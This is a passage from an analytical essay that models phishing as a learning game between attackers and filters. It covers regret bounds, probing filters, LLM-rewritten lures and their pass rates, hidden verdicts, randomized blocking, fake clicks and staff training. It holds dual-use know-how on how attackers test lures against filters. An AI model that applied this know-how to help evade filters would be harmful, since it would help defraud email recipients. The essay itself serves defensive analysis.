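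*Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors* (Coşa and Eliáš, 2025) gives an algorithm whose regret grows at the same rate in *T* but slightly more slowly with *m*. This is unlikely to help the attacker, because all these results require the defender's way of reacting to stay the same, while real filters get new rules and training data. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) proves that in a richer class of games, where each move can affect later rounds, no learner can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent whose way of reacting changes over time.

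### When changing lures costs money

Some attackers also have to pay each time they change lures, perhaps for a new web domain. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, worked out how this and other complications affect regret. The table shows how regret grows in each phishing case, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million messages, √*T* is 1,000 and *T*^(2/3) is 10,000.

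| Defender | Attacker sees only the result of the lure sent | Attacker sees how every lure would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't react to the attacker | √*T* | √*T* |
| Doesn't react, but each change of lure has a cost | *T*^(2/3) | √*T* |
| Reacts to recent messages | *T*^(2/3) | *T*^(2/3) |
| Reacts to everything ever sent | *T* | *T* |

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved the lower limit on regret with switching costs in a model where rewards could drift without bound. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) then proved it for rewards that stay between 0 and 1, as clicks do.

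The proofs use two options whose rewards rise and fall together at random, with a small constant gap between them. A learner who stays with one option sees only the shared ups and downs, and can detect the gap only by switching. If the gap is 0.01 and there are a million rounds, the learner needs about 10,000 switches to find the better option, which uses up 10,000 clicks if each switch loses one. A learner who doesn't switch that often can't tell which option is better, and loses thousands of clicks by using the wrong one.

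Algorithms like EXP3 are especially vulnerable to switching costs. Dekel and colleagues show that if an algorithm achieves √*T* regret when there are no switching costs, an opponent can force it to switch on a large share of rounds.

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) settles the exact growth rate, which is smaller than *T*^(2/3) by a factor of about log^(2/3) *T*. Sending one lure throughout each block, as in the method of Arora and colleagues, is not the best approach when switching is costly. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times within a block, at random moments, and gives the most weight to results just before and after a switch. This makes sense for phishing too, since two messages sent a minute apart face nearly the same filters, whereas results from Monday and Friday may differ because the filters changed.

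Switching costs probably don't slow many phishers this much. Rewording a lure is almost free, and an attacker who has built two fake websites can alternate between them without paying again. A mass mailer can also send two lures in the same hour to different halves of a list, so any drift affects both equally. The *T*^(2/3) result, by contrast, assumes that the learner sees one option at a time. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also show that if rewards are random but their averages stay fixed, a learner needs very few switches. The *T*^(2/3) result matters most for attackers who must replace something, such as a blocked domain, each time they switch.

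### When defenders learn too

So far the defender has followed a fixed rule or an arbitrary one. Real defenders also try things and keep what works, so the natural model is a game in which both attacker and defender learn.

Suppose an attacker can pose as a bank or as a parcel company. Bank lures get 12% of recipients to click, and parcel lures get 6%. The defender can screen for only one type of lure at a time, and screening stops that type completely. If the defender always screens for bank lures, the attacker sends parcel lures and gets a 6% click rate. If the defender always screens for parcel lures, the attacker sends bank lures and gets 12%.

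The defender does best by screening for bank lures at random two-thirds of the time. Bank lures then get through a third of the time and parcel lures two-thirds of the time, and each earns 4%. The attacker can guarantee 4% by sending bank lures a third of the time. This 4% is called the value of the game. A game is zero-sum if each side's gain is the other's loss, and every zero-sum game with finitely many options has a value. The attacker sends the better lure less often than the worse one because the defender watches for it more closely.

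Neither side needs to know the value of the game in advance. Auer and colleagues prove that a player who uses a version of EXP3 in an unknown zero-sum game earns, on average, at least nearly that value, with any shortfall shrinking roughly as 1/√*T*. According to *Multiplicative weights, equalizers, and P=PPAD* (2016), Freund and Schapire proved in 1999 that a related algorithm converges to the value against any opponent.

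When both sides learn, their regrets bound the result from both directions. If *v* is the value, *Rₐ* is the attacker's regret and *R_d* is the defender's (the extra clicks allowed compared with the best fixed way of screening), the attacker's average clicks per message lie between

*v* − *Rₐ*/*T* and *v* + *R_d*/*T*

The proof in *Let's be Honest* (2018) relies on the same relation. Suppose each side's regret is 2√*T*. Over 10,000 messages that is 200 clicks, so the attacker's average click rate is between 2% and 6%. Over a million messages, the rate is between 3.8% and 4.2%.

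If a better algorithm halves the attacker's regret, the lower limit rises from 2% to 3% over 10,000 messages, and from 3.8% to 3.9% over a million. The upper limit doesn't change, because it depends only on the defender's regret. A faster attacker can be surer of getting the game's value, but can exceed it only to the extent that the defender learns slowly. In this model, faster learning helps the attacker mainly early on.

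Average play can settle even when play from round to round does not. *Minimizing Regret on Reflexive Banach Spaces and Learning Nash Equilibria* (2016) proves that if both players' regret per round approaches zero, the overall frequencies with which they use their options approach an equilibrium. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes that results of this kind concern average play, not what the players do in a given round. Learning can even move play away from the equilibrium. For example, attackers might send mostly bank lures until defenders focus on them, then switch to parcel lures. A defender who looked only at the worst week would think they were losing, even if the average over the year was close to the value of the game.

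*Adversarial Online Learning with Variable Plays in the Pursuit-Evasion Game* (Wang and Masoud, 2021) comes closer to a real security problem by studying attacks on vehicle sensors. The attacker uses EXP3 to choose one sensor to compromise, while the defender uses a related algorithm to choose several to scan. If all sensors are worth the same, the equilibrium doesn't depend on which algorithms the players use, as long as both have vanishing regret. With ten sensors and three scans per round, for example, the attacker should succeed about 70% of the time. When sensors differ in worth, Wang and Masoud can only give upper and lower bounds on the attacker's average reward.

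### Does phishing ever settle?

The game between attackers and filters isn't strictly zero-sum, because a filter that wrongly blocks a message from a real bank harms the customer without helping any attacker. If screening closely for bank lures blocked so much genuine bank mail that it did more harm than the lures, the defender wouldn't screen bank mail closely. The attacker would then send only bank lures and get 12%, three times the value of the simple game. Better learning wouldn't help this defender, who would already be making the right choice.

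New lures can also raise the game's value for the attacker, however well or quickly either side learns. Suppose the attacker finds a third pretext that works as well as the bank one, and the defender can still screen for only one. The value rises from 4% to 6%. Real filters can look for many pretexts at once, so the effect should be smaller in practice.

A new lure that doesn't change the value can still help the attacker by making the defender start learning again. With a regret of 2√*T*, a defender who starts afresh every 10,000 messages could allow an average click rate of up to 6%, compared with up to 4.2% if the game changed only once in a million messages. An attacker who keeps bringing in new lures might therefore stay above the value indefinitely, if the defender can't carry over what they learned from the old ones.

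Attackers and filters probably never reach a balance on individual wordings. The lures in the earlier example lasted 160 to 860 uses when defenders responded in one to eight hours, far short of the 13,400 messages at which EXP3's guarantee for 50 lures becomes meaningful. A balance is more likely on pretexts, because there are fewer of them and they last longer. With ten pretexts and a 10% click rate, the threshold is about 1,600 messages, which a large campaign passes almost immediately. Attackers and filters may already be close to a balance on old pretexts such as the suspended bank account, while new ones may give attackers a temporary advantage.

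All these calculations assume that the attacker sees the true result of every message before choosing the next. Defenders have some control over that.

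## Hiding, delaying and falsifying the attacker's feedback

An attacker can learn from people or from filters. People respond slowly and rarely. Telling a 10% click rate from a 3.7% one takes about 250 recipients per lure, and those who click may take hours to open the email. A filter responds to every message, usually within seconds. If it always treats the same message the same way, one probe shows whether a lure gets through. If its response varies, so that one lure passes 90% of the time and another 10%, telling them apart takes only two or three probes of each, by the formula for comparing click rates.

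Attackers also send probes to mailboxes they own, so no recipient reports them. Sellers of phishing kits advertise tests against filters. But the defender, who runs the filter, can withhold, delay or falsify its verdict, or make it less predictable.

### How many probes it takes

In the early paper *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game against a spammer who knows exactly how the filter works. They trained a standard filter on 2,412 genuine messages and 481 spam messages, and it missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A second filter, designed to anticipate these additions, missed only 93.

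Dalvi and colleagues then let both sides continue adapting, and the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Words that helped spam through in one round became evidence of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they became useful again.

Real attackers don't have a copy of the filter's internal weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many probes an attacker needs to make up for that. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and can submit any other message to see the verdict. The attacker also has an ideal message, the one that would sell best, and looks for the changes that get it delivered with the least loss of effectiveness.

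Lowd and Meek studied linear filters, which give each feature of a message a weight, add up the weights and block the message if the total is too high. They proved that the number of probes an attacker needs grows only polynomially with the number of features, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it. If the features are words that are either present or absent, working out whether a particular word matters to the filter at all can be computationally intractable, but the attacker can still find a passing message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

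They also ran the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of probes ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and how many words the attacker considered. The worst case took about 6.5 million. More than half of the successful runs came within 17% of the minimum number of changes. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attacker never found a useful starting point.

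At 1,000 probes an hour, 9,000 probes take nine hours and 261,000 take 11 days. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and expected that an attacker who knew something about spam could manage with far fewer. But their filters gave consistent verdicts and never changed. Lowd and Meek left open what happens if a filter's verdicts are noisy or its owner retrains it often.

Attackers with a language model can have it rewrite the whole message and see whether the new version passes, so they don't need to search word by word. In the earlier example of a kit that rewrites blocked lures, this approach took ten probes on average.

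### Practising on the wrong filter

Attackers can test phishing emails in secret by running their own spam filter. SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, is free to download, and an attacker can send a private copy a million test emails. The drawback is that a different filter protects the victims.

Josten and Weis (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, reword old spam that SpamAssassin had caught, then sent it through the filter again. This cost about 0.17 cents per email. The filter let through 73.7% of the reworded emails, but none of the same set got through when suspicious words were swapped for milder ones.

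The researchers measured the 73.7% after removing most of the emails' headers, the technical lines that record details such as sender and route. When the emails kept their original headers, only 9.4% of the reworded versions passed.

| | Most headers removed | Original headers |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails sent before rewording | 2,091 | 2,361 |
| Caught before rewording | 189 (9%) | 1,457 (62%) |
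| Reworded emails sent | 137 | 1,135 |
| Reworded emails that passed | 101 (73.7%) | 107 (9.4%) |

The numbers in the third row are smaller mainly because GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about a fifth of the requests. The newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95% of them.

SpamAssassin caught few emails on their text alone, and rewording got most of those through. When it could also use the headers, rewording made much less difference. Josten and Weis's figure of 95.8% for the whole process mostly counts emails that had already passed before rewording. They note that the spam was almost 20 years old and that they used the filter's default settings. Both could have made the filter look weaker than a well-maintained one would be today.

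Josten (2025), in *Large Language Models as a Cyber Threat*, listed countermeasures and tests of other text-based defenses as next steps. Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) had already tested commercial filters in *Next-Generation Phishing*, using 2,000 emails, half of them phishing. They sent original and reworded phishing emails to Gmail accounts they had set up, and ran them through SpamAssassin and Proofpoint, a commercial filter. Detection fell notably on every system after rewording, even though the sender details stayed the same. This is stronger evidence than a test on SpamAssassin alone, but the Gmail accounts, like an attacker's test mailboxes, lacked a real employee's history of correspondence.

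Defenders can train detectors on reworded emails too. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a filter's accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. In another experiment it describes, training a phishing detector on deliberately altered emails raised its F1 score from 86.2% to 91.7%. The F1 score combines the share of phishing caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

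The best evidence on whether success against one filter carries over to another is a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, who tested ten detectors without retraining them. Nine did worse on phishing written by language models than on phishing written by people, though the two sets of emails came from different sources, so authorship may not be the only reason. Results also varied widely between detectors. Of the phishing emails written by the model DeepSeek, SecureNet caught 7.4% and XGBoost caught 87.8%. An attacker who practised on SecureNet would therefore greatly overestimate how many of these emails would get past XGBoost.

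The two filters scored almost the same on these emails (0.197 for XGBoost and 0.196 for the other) on a measure that also counts genuine mail wrongly blocked, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. XGBoost must therefore have blocked a lot of genuine mail as well. The attacker still faces the same problem whether the target's filter is accurate or just strict.

Practicing at home mainly helps attackers weed out lures that almost any filter would catch. To learn how the target's filter behaves, they have to send it test messages, which the defender can see.

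### The adversarial cycle at Facebook

Facebook had to deal with such attackers early, and its engineers described their approach in unusual detail. Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, divide the contest into four phases:

1. **Attack.** The attack is under way and Facebook hasn't noticed it.
2. **Detect.** Facebook has noticed it but is still preparing a response.
3. **Defense.** The response works, and the attacker hasn't yet realised.
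4. **Mutate.** The attacker has realised and is looking for a way round it.

Then the cycle starts again. Facebook tried to shorten the first two phases, which benefit the attacker, and lengthen the last two, which benefit the defender.

One phishing attack shows why the early phases matter. The attacker sent links to a fake page from a small set of accounts, then used the accounts of people who fell for it to send more links, and the volume grew rapidly. Facebook detected the attack in its eighth hour and began returning the accounts to their owners, after which the volume fell. If an attack like this doubled every hour, catching it one hour sooner would halve the total number of messages.

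This is why Stein and colleagues would rather respond quickly than accurately. They consider a 2% false-positive rate today, on an attack affecting 1,000 users, better than a 1% rate tomorrow, when the same attack affects 100,000. Most phishing emails don't spread from victim to victim this way, so the argument is weaker for email, except when attackers send lures from stolen accounts.

To lengthen the mutate phase, Facebook looked for features of an attack that were hard to change. In an earlier campaign, phishers had sent messages with predictable subject lines. When Facebook filtered these, the attackers disguised the text. Facebook then used spam reports and the network addresses that the messages came from, and the attackers had to get hold of botnets and proxy networks to continue. In a talk the same year, *Protecting the Graph*, Stein (2011) said, "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is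 cheaper!" Language models have since made text even easier to change. A filter that relies on wording gives the attacker a short mutate phase that takes little effort, however accurate the filter is when deployed.

Facebook lengthened the defense phase by hiding its defense from attackers. Someone logged in to a suspected phishing account could still see the messages it had sent, but nobody else could. An attacker who checked would find the messages in place and carry on.

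Mail providers can do something similar by accepting a message and then hiding it. But an attacker with a test mailbox at the same provider can check whether the message appears there, whereas Facebook controlled what both the sender and the recipient saw. To fool that attacker, the provider would have to recognise the test mailbox and deliver the lure there while blocking it everywhere else.

### What hiding a verdict costs the attacker

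*Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) describes how John Graham-Cumming, in 2006, distinguished passive attacks on a filter, in which the spammer gets no feedback and can only make educated guesses, from active attacks, in which the spammer learns from feedback what works. A defender who hides the filter's verdicts forces an active attacker to guess, at least for a while.

Hiding feedback can't conceal a block for long if the lure is good, because the attacker can learn from a lack of clicks. If a lure normally gets clicks from 10% of recipients, there is only about a 4% chance that 30 unblocked messages would get none, so an attacker who sees no clicks can conclude that something has blocked the lure. With a click rate of 3.7%, it takes about 80 messages to be equally sure. With the 0.003% rate of the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign, it takes about 100,000.

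These figures count messages and leave out the attacker's wait for people to read their email, which could take most of a day. An attacker who sends 100 messages an hour and takes 24 hours to notice a block wastes 2,400 messages, more than half the number of people with public information at TU Braunschweig.

A one-day delay in feedback would rule out long searches in which each step depends on the last, but it would set back an attacker who can guess in parallel by only a day. If each of Lowd and Meek's 9,000 probes had to wait a day for the previous verdict, the search would take about 25 years. An attacker with a language model could instead send 30 rewrites at once and read all the results the next day. If each rewrite had a 10% chance of getting through, at least one would do so 96% of the time. Sending the rewrites together might, however, make it easier for the provider to connect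 them.

### Blocking at once and revealing late

Defenders also learn from attackers' behaviour, so an attacker can mislead them by changing that behaviour. In an old trick called Bayesian poisoning, spammers put ordinary words into their messages. If the filter's owner trains it on those messages, it starts to treat the words as signs of spam and becomes less reliable. The spammer gives up some effectiveness now to make the filter worse later.

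Similarly, in the game with bank and parcel lures, an attacker could send a burst of weak parcel lures to draw the defender's screening away from bank lures before sending them.

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) shows how to remove most of an opponent's incentive to give misleading responses to a defender who is learning from them. In the paper's model, the defender commits to a strategy in each round and the opponent responds. The defender doesn't know the opponent's payoffs and has to infer them from the responses. The opponent knows how the defender learns and cares about future payoffs, but discounts them by a factor of *γ*, between 0 and 1, for each round of delay.

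Suppose the defender waits *D* rounds before using anything it has observed, and the opponent can earn at most 1 per round. Misleading the defender now can only change payoffs from *D* rounds ahead, so it can gain the opponent at most

*γ*^*D* + *γ*^(*D*+1) + *γ*^(*D*+2) + … = *γ*^*D* / (1 − *γ*)

The opponent therefore won't give up more than this amount now in order to mislead. With *γ* = 0.9 and a delay of one round, the limit is 9, which has no effect because the opponent has at most 1 to give up. With a delay of 50 rounds, the limit is about 0.05, so the opponent acts almost as if the future didn't matter. For a more patient opponent with *γ* = 0.99, the same limit requires a delay of about 760 rounds.

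Haghtalab and colleagues also prove that designing a learner for delayed information is equivalent to designing one that acts in batches. A filter retrained weekly on the previous week's mail gives an attacker less reason to manipulate it than one that adjusts after every message, but the defender learns more slowly. The simplest method, which runs *D* separate copies of the learner in turn, can multiply the defender's regret by *D*. For several kinds of game, including one about protecting targets from attack, Haghtalab and colleagues found methods for which the delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it.

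Delaying the attacker's feedback seems to contradict the case for speed, since the attacker can keep using a lure until defenders block it. Facebook's engineers built their system so that they could update it without taking it offline.

The conflict mostly goes away if defenders decide separately whether to block a lure, when to let the attacker find out, and how to change the filter's general rules. They should block the lure at once, because an attacker gains nothing by getting their own lure blocked. They can delay revealing the block, for the same reasons Facebook hid its blocks. They can update the general rules in batches, since a manipulative attacker is trying to influence those rules.

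Haghtalab and colleagues' result supports only the use of batches. It doesn't cover secrecy, because it assumes that the opponent sees the defender's strategy. Secrecy helps separately, by slowing the attacker's learning.

If a provider retrains its filter on Sundays and a new pretext appears on Monday, the filter will apply its old rules to that pretext all week, and defenders will have to catch each lure individually. An attacker can also abuse instant blocking by falsely reporting genuine mail. Stein and colleagues dealt with this by giving less weight to unreliable reporters and limiting how much each could report.

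### Making the verdict random

A defender can also make each probe less informative by randomizing its verdicts. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, studied a game in which the defender can use any filter and is penalized for every genuine message it blocks. They found that both sides must randomize at equilibrium, the point at which neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The defender's best filter scores each message and blocks it if the score is above a randomly drawn threshold.

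For example, the bank and parcel lures above get 12 and 6 clicks per 100 delivered messages. Suppose that having 100 messages blocked also reduces the attacker's payoff by the equivalent of 3 clicks, perhaps because it uses up a sending account. If the filter always blocks bank lures and never blocks parcel lures, the attacker sends parcel lures and gets 6 clicks per 100 messages.

Now suppose the filter blocks bank lures 60% of the time and parcel lures a third of the time. Bank lures earn 0.4 × 12 − 0.6 × 3 = 3, and parcel lures earn 0.67 × 6 − 0.33 × 3 = 3. The two lures earn the same, and the attacker's earnings have halved. The defender can do this with one random threshold by giving bank lures a score of 0.6 and parcel lures a score of 0.33, drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each message, and blocking the message if its score is at least that number.

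Genuine bank mail that looks the same to the filter also has a 60% chance of being blocked. In the model, the defender should therefore reduce the attacker's earnings only until the harm from losing more genuine mail would outweigh the fraud prevented.

An attacker would need about 51 probes of each lure to distinguish the two passing rates, 40% and 67%, to the usual scientific standard, compared with one if the filter were predictable. Distinguishing 50% from 55% would take about 1,560 probes of each. Randomness therefore brings the filter's feedback closer to the rare, noisy clicks that make lures hard to test on people.

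This defense doesn't depend on secrecy, either. It limits what the attacker can earn whatever the attacker does, so working out the exact probabilities brings no further gain. That is an advantage over hidden verdicts, which stop working once the attacker notices them.

A random filter delivers some messages that it should block. If it draws a new number for every copy, an attacker who sends a bank lure to 1,000 people gets about 400 copies through. If it draws one number per lure and reuses it, the attacker can keep rewording the lure until a version draws a number that lets it through. Randomness therefore makes most sense for messages that are hard to classify anyway. The filter should always block a lure that several people have already reported.

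### Spotting the probes

An attacker's probes leave traces, and thousands of messages that differ by a few words would be conspicuous to a provider that looked for them. Facebook kept running counts for about 500 combinations of features, such as how often a link had appeared on one channel in the past hour, and updated them within 10 to 15 milliseconds. Slower systems looked for more complicated patterns within seconds or over a day.

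Facebook also used approximate text matching to find copies of chain letters, but Stein and colleagues say it worked mainly because the people who forward chain letters aren't trying to evade detection. An attacker with a language model does try to evade it, and needs perhaps ten probes instead of 9,000. Ten differently worded messages won't stand out among the millions a provider handles.

Defenders might find the test mailboxes more easily than the messages. SpamGPT's screenshot showed four. An attacker who divided ten rewrites of each of 100 lures among four mailboxes would send 250 suspicious messages to each. Few real people receive that much phishing and little else. Attackers could disguise test mailboxes by signing up for newsletters and exchanging ordinary mail, or spread the probes over hundreds of accounts, but they would have to set all of this up and maintain it. Stein and colleagues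 would also call a mailbox with a believable history expensive to change.

A provider that recognised an attacker's test mailbox would do better to leave it open, since closing it would prompt the attacker to open another. The provider could collect the lures that arrive there, which are advance copies of the next mailing, and keep delivering them to that mailbox after blocking them everywhere else. The value of this approach depends on how often providers manage to identify test mailboxes, which is an open question.

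### False clicks

Defenders can also add false results to the attacker's click logs. They already do this by accident when their scanners open links in suspicious emails, as they did with Storm's pharmacy links.

Suppose scanners open the links in a random share of messages, and the attacker can't tell these visits from human ones. The table shows how many recipients per lure the attacker then needs to distinguish a 10% click rate from a 3.7% one.

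| Share of messages whose links a scanner opens | Apparent click rates | Recipients per lure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% and 3.7% | 250 |
| 20% | 28.0% and 23.0% | 1,170 |
| 50% | 55.0% and 51.9% | 3,900 |
| 90% | 91.0% and 90.4% | 33,000 |

If defenders scanned half of all messages, the attacker would need about 16 times as many messages to complete the test. Lures in the earlier example lasted at most 860 uses, so this attacker would run out of uses long before finishing.

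The weak point is the assumption that the visits look human. Researchers studying Storm separated people from programs in their logs, and a competent attacker can try the same. An attacker can also ignore clicks and count submitted passwords, which a scanner doesn't supply unless it is built to enter fake ones.

### Steering a learner

Scanners add noise to every lure alike, but choosing which results to falsify is much more powerful. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) studies someone who can alter each result before a bandit learner sees it. Its motivating case is a dishonest seller manipulating a shopping site's recommendations, so the learner is the victim. In phishing, the learner would be the attacker, and the defender would alter the results.

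If a learner's average regret per round shrinks toward zero, an interferer can provably make it choose the option the interferer wants almost every time. The number of altered results grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The interferer needs to know how fast the learner's regret grows, but not which algorithm it uses.

The simplest version of the method leaves the target option's results alone and makes every other option appear to fail. Suppose an attacker has two lures, with click rates of 10% and 3.7%, and the defender wants the attacker to prefer the weaker one. The defender blocks every click on the stronger lure. The attacker now sees click rates of 0% and 3.7%, so each use of the stronger lure appears to lose 0.037 clicks on average. The attacker's algorithm has a guaranteed limit on its total regret, and dividing that limit by 0.037 gives the largest number of times, on average,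 that it can use the stronger lure.

Under EXP3's bound, the attacker uses the stronger lure at most about 16,000 times in a million messages, or 1.6% of the time. The defender has to stop about 1,600 clicks, and the attacker gets roughly 36,000 clicks instead of nearly 100,000. Over 10,000 messages, the limit is about 1,600 uses, or 16%, so steering works better in long campaigns.

Faster learning helps an attacker only if the feedback is true. A more efficient algorithm responds more quickly to false results, so it is easier to steer. If the algorithm has half the regret, the limit on its uses of the stronger lure also halves.

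Defenders are partly able to mislead attackers by stopping clicks on the stronger lure and leaving the weaker one alone. Facebook sent clicks on outside links through its own servers, and Microsoft checks links when readers click them, so either can stop a click before it reaches the attacker's site. But the defender has to recognise the stronger lure, and could then simply block it. Leaving the weaker lure alone would also mean letting 3.7% of its recipients be deceived, which few mail providers would want to defend in public.

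A more acceptable version is to block every lure and fake clicks on one of them, so that the attacker keeps sending a lure that reaches nobody. Ma and Zhou's general method covers this case, in which the target option earns nothing by itself. For a learner such as EXP3, the fake click rate could start at 100% and fall gradually to about 3% by the millionth message, for a total of about 42,000 fake clicks. Faking a constant 3.7% would take 37,000, so the slower growth in fake clicks under the theorem doesn't yet reduce the total at this scale.

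The deception would last until the attacker noticed, perhaps about five days later, that thousands of clicks had produced no income. The attacker would then probably stop trusting the logs. That would still help the defender somewhat, because the attacker would have to learn from payments alone, which are a much rarer and slower signal than clicks.

### Mail that vanishes

Nearly all of these methods can harm honest senders. If a mail server rejects a genuine message, the sender gets an error and can call instead. If the server accepts the message and hides it, the sender assumes that it arrived, so a job applicant, for example, may never learn why nobody replied.

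Dalvi and colleagues called the loss of a genuine email "potentially disastrous", and tried treating it as 10, 100 and 1,000 times as bad as letting one piece of spam through. Fawcett's threshold for blocking a message rises with this ratio. At his ratio of ten to one, the filter should hide only messages it considers at least 91% likely to be bad. If an error notice reduced the ratio to three to one, because the sender can try again, the filter could refuse anything above 75%. For messages between 75% and 91%, the defender has to choose between blocking them openly, which lets the attacker know they were blocked, and delivering them.

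A sensible filter would therefore reject moderately suspicious messages with a notice and silently block only those it is nearly certain about. Attackers would still get feedback on their borderline lures, which are the ones they most want to improve. The junk folder is a compromise because the sender gets no notice but the recipient can still recover the message. However, attackers can see that a message went to junk in any test mailbox the provider hasn't identified.

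Providers could measure how much genuine mail they hide. When Facebook introduced a rule, it could exempt a small group of the affected users and compare what happened to them. If the rule labelled certain friend requests as unwanted, for instance, Facebook could see how many of them the exempt users rejected. A mail provider could move a random 1% of its hidden messages to the recipients' junk folders, with a warning and disabled links, and count how many the recipients moved to their inboxes. If they moved 20 of every 10,000, the provider would know that at least 0.2% of the messages it hid were genuine, and probably more, because many people never check their junk folder.

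## Making every lure worth less

Hidden verdicts and false clicks make it harder for attackers to find a good lure. Defenders can also reduce what attackers gain from one. If a stolen password no longer opens an account, an attacker who has learned the most persuasive way to ask for passwords has gained very little.

### Why lower payoffs weaken testing

Testing uses up the attacker's money, time and recipients, so it is worthwhile only if the best lure earns enough more than a typical one to make up for them. A defense that cuts every lure's earnings by the same proportion cuts the difference between them by that proportion too. Testing still uses up much of what it did before, so a large enough cut makes it a waste.

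Suppose an attacker has 10,000 recipients and ten lures. One lure has a 10% click rate and the other nine have 3.7%, the rates of the two kinds of AI email in Braunschweig. If the attacker picks a lure at random and sends it to everyone, the expected total is 433 clicks. If the attacker first tries each lure on 250 people and sends the winner to the remaining 7,500, the total is about 858, a gain of 425 clicks.

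At the earlier estimate of $3.20 per click, those 425 clicks are worth $1,360. If the test costs $1,000, for nine more fake websites and several days of work, the attacker comes out $360 ahead. If a defense halves the earnings per click, the same clicks bring in $680, and the attacker loses $320 by testing.

The result depends heavily on the $1,000 cost of testing, which software that builds fake sites and reads the logs could cut to $100. Testing would then still pay for itself if earnings halved. Sending 10,000 emails at five cents each also costs $500. An attacker who doesn't test loses money once a click earns less than about $1.15, but one who tests for $100 stays in profit until a click earns about $0.70. A moderate cut in payoffs may drive out attackers who don't test and leave the ones who do.

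How much attackers gain from finding the best lure also depends on how much a defense weakens each one. If it removes the same number of clicks from every lure, the best lure keeps its full lead over the others. If it stops only the weak lures, finding the best one becomes more valuable.

Defenses that lower the click rate, rather than the earnings per click, also slow down an attacker's tests, because comparing lures takes more recipients when clicks are rare. If click rates of 10% and 3.7% both halved, an attacker would need about 520 recipients per lure to tell them apart instead of 250. The obvious way to lower click rates is to train the people who click.

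### What training does to click rates

Many companies send their staff harmless phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. The most informative trial of this took place at UC San Diego Health, a large US hospital system. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight monthly exercises from 2023, covering 19,789 employees and ten lures. The hospital system randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950. Clickers in the control group saw an error page. Clickers in the other four groups saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and each format had a generic version and a version about the email they had just fallen for.

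Across the ten lures, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower for trained staff than for the control group. The table shows five of the lures, with the four training groups averaged together.

| Subject of the lure | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
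| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of all ten lures | 13.8% | 12.0% |

Training removed two-thirds of the clicks on the login lure and almost none on the vacation lure. Among untrained staff, an attacker who knows the best lure gets 17.3 more clicks per 100 emails than one who picks a lure at random, and among trained staff the advantage is 18.7 clicks. The increase could be chance, but there is no sign that training made testing less worthwhile. The test would also need few emails, since about 50 recipients per lure are enough to tell the vacation email from a typical one.

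The training had a small effect partly because people hardly looked at it. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Staff who had completed an interactive exercise had about 19% lower odds of clicking later than staff who hadn't. They may have been more careful to begin with, although Ho and colleagues point out that people who completed the plain advice pages did no better afterwards. The training also reaches only those who click. About 10% of staff clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth. The mandatory annual security course made no measurable difference.

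Earlier results were worse. In the 15-month company experiment that tested the reporting button, Lain and colleagues also showed a training page to half of the participants when they fell for an email. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, compared with 2,155 in the other half. One possible reason is that the page reassured people. In a questionnaire, 43% of respondents who remembered the page said seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% took it to mean the company was protecting them from bad emails.

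A later trial by some of the same researchers helps explain why the results vary. Lain, Jost and colleagues (*Content, Nudges and Incentives*, 2024) sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. A warning about the consequences of failing future tests worked as well as training material, which suggests the benefit comes from being reminded that phishing exists. Rewards for reporting emails did not help.

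In *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues followed 19,341 university staff through 17 phishing exercises. They estimate that clicking on one email and seeing the training page made a person between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next. Everyone who clicked was sent to the page, so the estimate combines the effects of clicking and training. Some pages seem to have avoided this increase, including those that clearly explained how to report an email.

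In the same records, 20% of staff who clicked on one email clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't. An attacker who keeps a list of past clickers can expect about twice as many clicks per email from them as from everyone else, without improving the lure.

Warnings did much better than training. In the 15-month experiment, some participants saw a banner above the simulated emails saying the message looked suspicious. Participants without banners clicked 3,964 times, those with a short banner 1,427 times, and those with a longer explanation 1,289 times. A cut of about two-thirds across all lures would substantially reduce the value of attackers' testing. But a mail system can put a banner only on messages it already suspects, and attackers can look for lures that don't trigger one. The company also added these banners only to its own test emails, so some staff may have learned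 that a banner meant an exercise.

### Logins that a fake site cannot reuse

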